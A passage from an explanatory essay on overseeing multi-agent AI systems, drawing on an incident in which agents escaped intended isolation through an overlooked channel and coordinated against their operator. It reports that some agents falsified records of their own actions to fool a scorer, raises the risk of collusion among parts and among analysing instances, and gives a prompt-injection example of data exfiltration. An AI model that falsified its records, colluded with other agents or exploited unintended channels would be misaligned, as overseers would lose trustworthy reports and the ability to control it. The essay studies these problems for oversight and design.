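The records were not fully reliable, because some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them apparently tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two reports may be describing different records. Agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. A part that meant to deceive its ruler could be much harder to catch, and the ruler would have to keep its records where the parts could not reach them.

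The overseers in this case were people with monitoring tools, not a superintelligence or another instance of the model they oversaw. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how a superintelligence would cope with its own parts. A superintelligence might read and understand 70,000 messages as they arrived.

The investigation itself is closer to the case of a mind inspecting its own copies. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These instances often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. An overseer that shares its parts' habits of thought may therefore follow their reasoning easily but also accept it too readily. The investigators caught the instances making many ordinary errors. They noticed no lies,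 but were not confident they would have detected any, and they worried that reading about collusion might encourage the instances to collude.

### Misunderstandings and conflicting aims

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, examines less dramatic failures in systems where several language-model agents share a job, such as writing a program. It sorts them into 14 kinds under three headings: poor specification of the task or the roles, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. In a breakdown between agents, one might withhold a fact that another needs, ignore another's advice, or fail to ask when its instructions are unclear. The paper calls these breakdowns "inter-agent misalignment", a term that can mislead because the agents may all have the same goal.

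The board at OpenAI had many failures of this sort. Agents duplicated each other's work, raised false alarms and apologised for them. They developed rules under which one agent could own a shared resource, put others on hold or veto a plan, and these sometimes worked well. In one case, an agent needed to replace a missing file that belonged to a teammate. It looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to reply.

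After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, as Lamport's loyal generals do. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, in which case the signature gave it no protection against impersonation.

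Conflicts between the agents' aims were milder. The volunteers cared about their own scores while the group wanted information, and the group usually got its way. One agent suspected that someone "reckless or malign" had overwritten its work, though a misunderstanding could have had the same effect. The serious conflict was between the agents and OpenAI, and better communication among the agents made it worse. A superintelligence that cleared up every misunderstanding among its parts would also make them better at conspiring.

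### Building from limited parts

A different response is to make the parts less capable. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose building AI systems from many specialised agents and limiting each one, for example in what it knows, how much it may compute, which tools it may use or whom it may contact. A company's assistant, for instance, should not include an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company, because an attacker could plant instructions on a web page and have that agent send out the data. If three agents have one of these powers each, the attacker has to get through the connections between them, which the designer can restrict and monitor.

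Agents can be limited in different ways. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs. One looks up the position in a stored table and plays the move that has worked best so far, and the other calculates ahead from the current position. More time to calculate makes the second program stronger but doesn't help the first. A designer who wants to keep a part weak therefore has to know which resource it depends on and guard that resource.

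The proposal challenges Tivy's first premise, that a large mind needs parts that can think for themselves. Hyland and colleagues point to cells, firms and scientific communities, which can do things that none of their parts could do alone. They admit that limited agents would achieve less with the same amount of computing, but think the loss is worth accepting to get parts that a designer can check and isolate. They do not claim that such systems are always preferable. They cite studies suggesting that several agents do well when work can be split into parallel or exploratory pieces, while a single agent does better when each step builds on the last or everything depends on one shared context.

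A coordinator still has to divide up the work. Hyland and colleagues warn that if this coordinator needs unlimited access and general ability, the system again has a single powerful mind, one level higher. They suggest giving coordinators narrow duties, having several check each other, and referring critical decisions to humans. Such a system would have no ruler of the kind Tivy describes, but it would need institutions such as voting, markets and audits. These have familiar weaknesses, and Hyland and colleagues list collusion as one of them.

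Theirs is a position paper, and the incident at OpenAI shows how much their proposal would require in practice. Each ExploitGym agent was already limited to a fixed budget, one task and an environment that was supposed to isolate it from the others. One overlooked connection was enough to undo that isolation. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed. Limiting each agent therefore does little to limit the group unless the designer also controls every channel between agents, including unintended ones.
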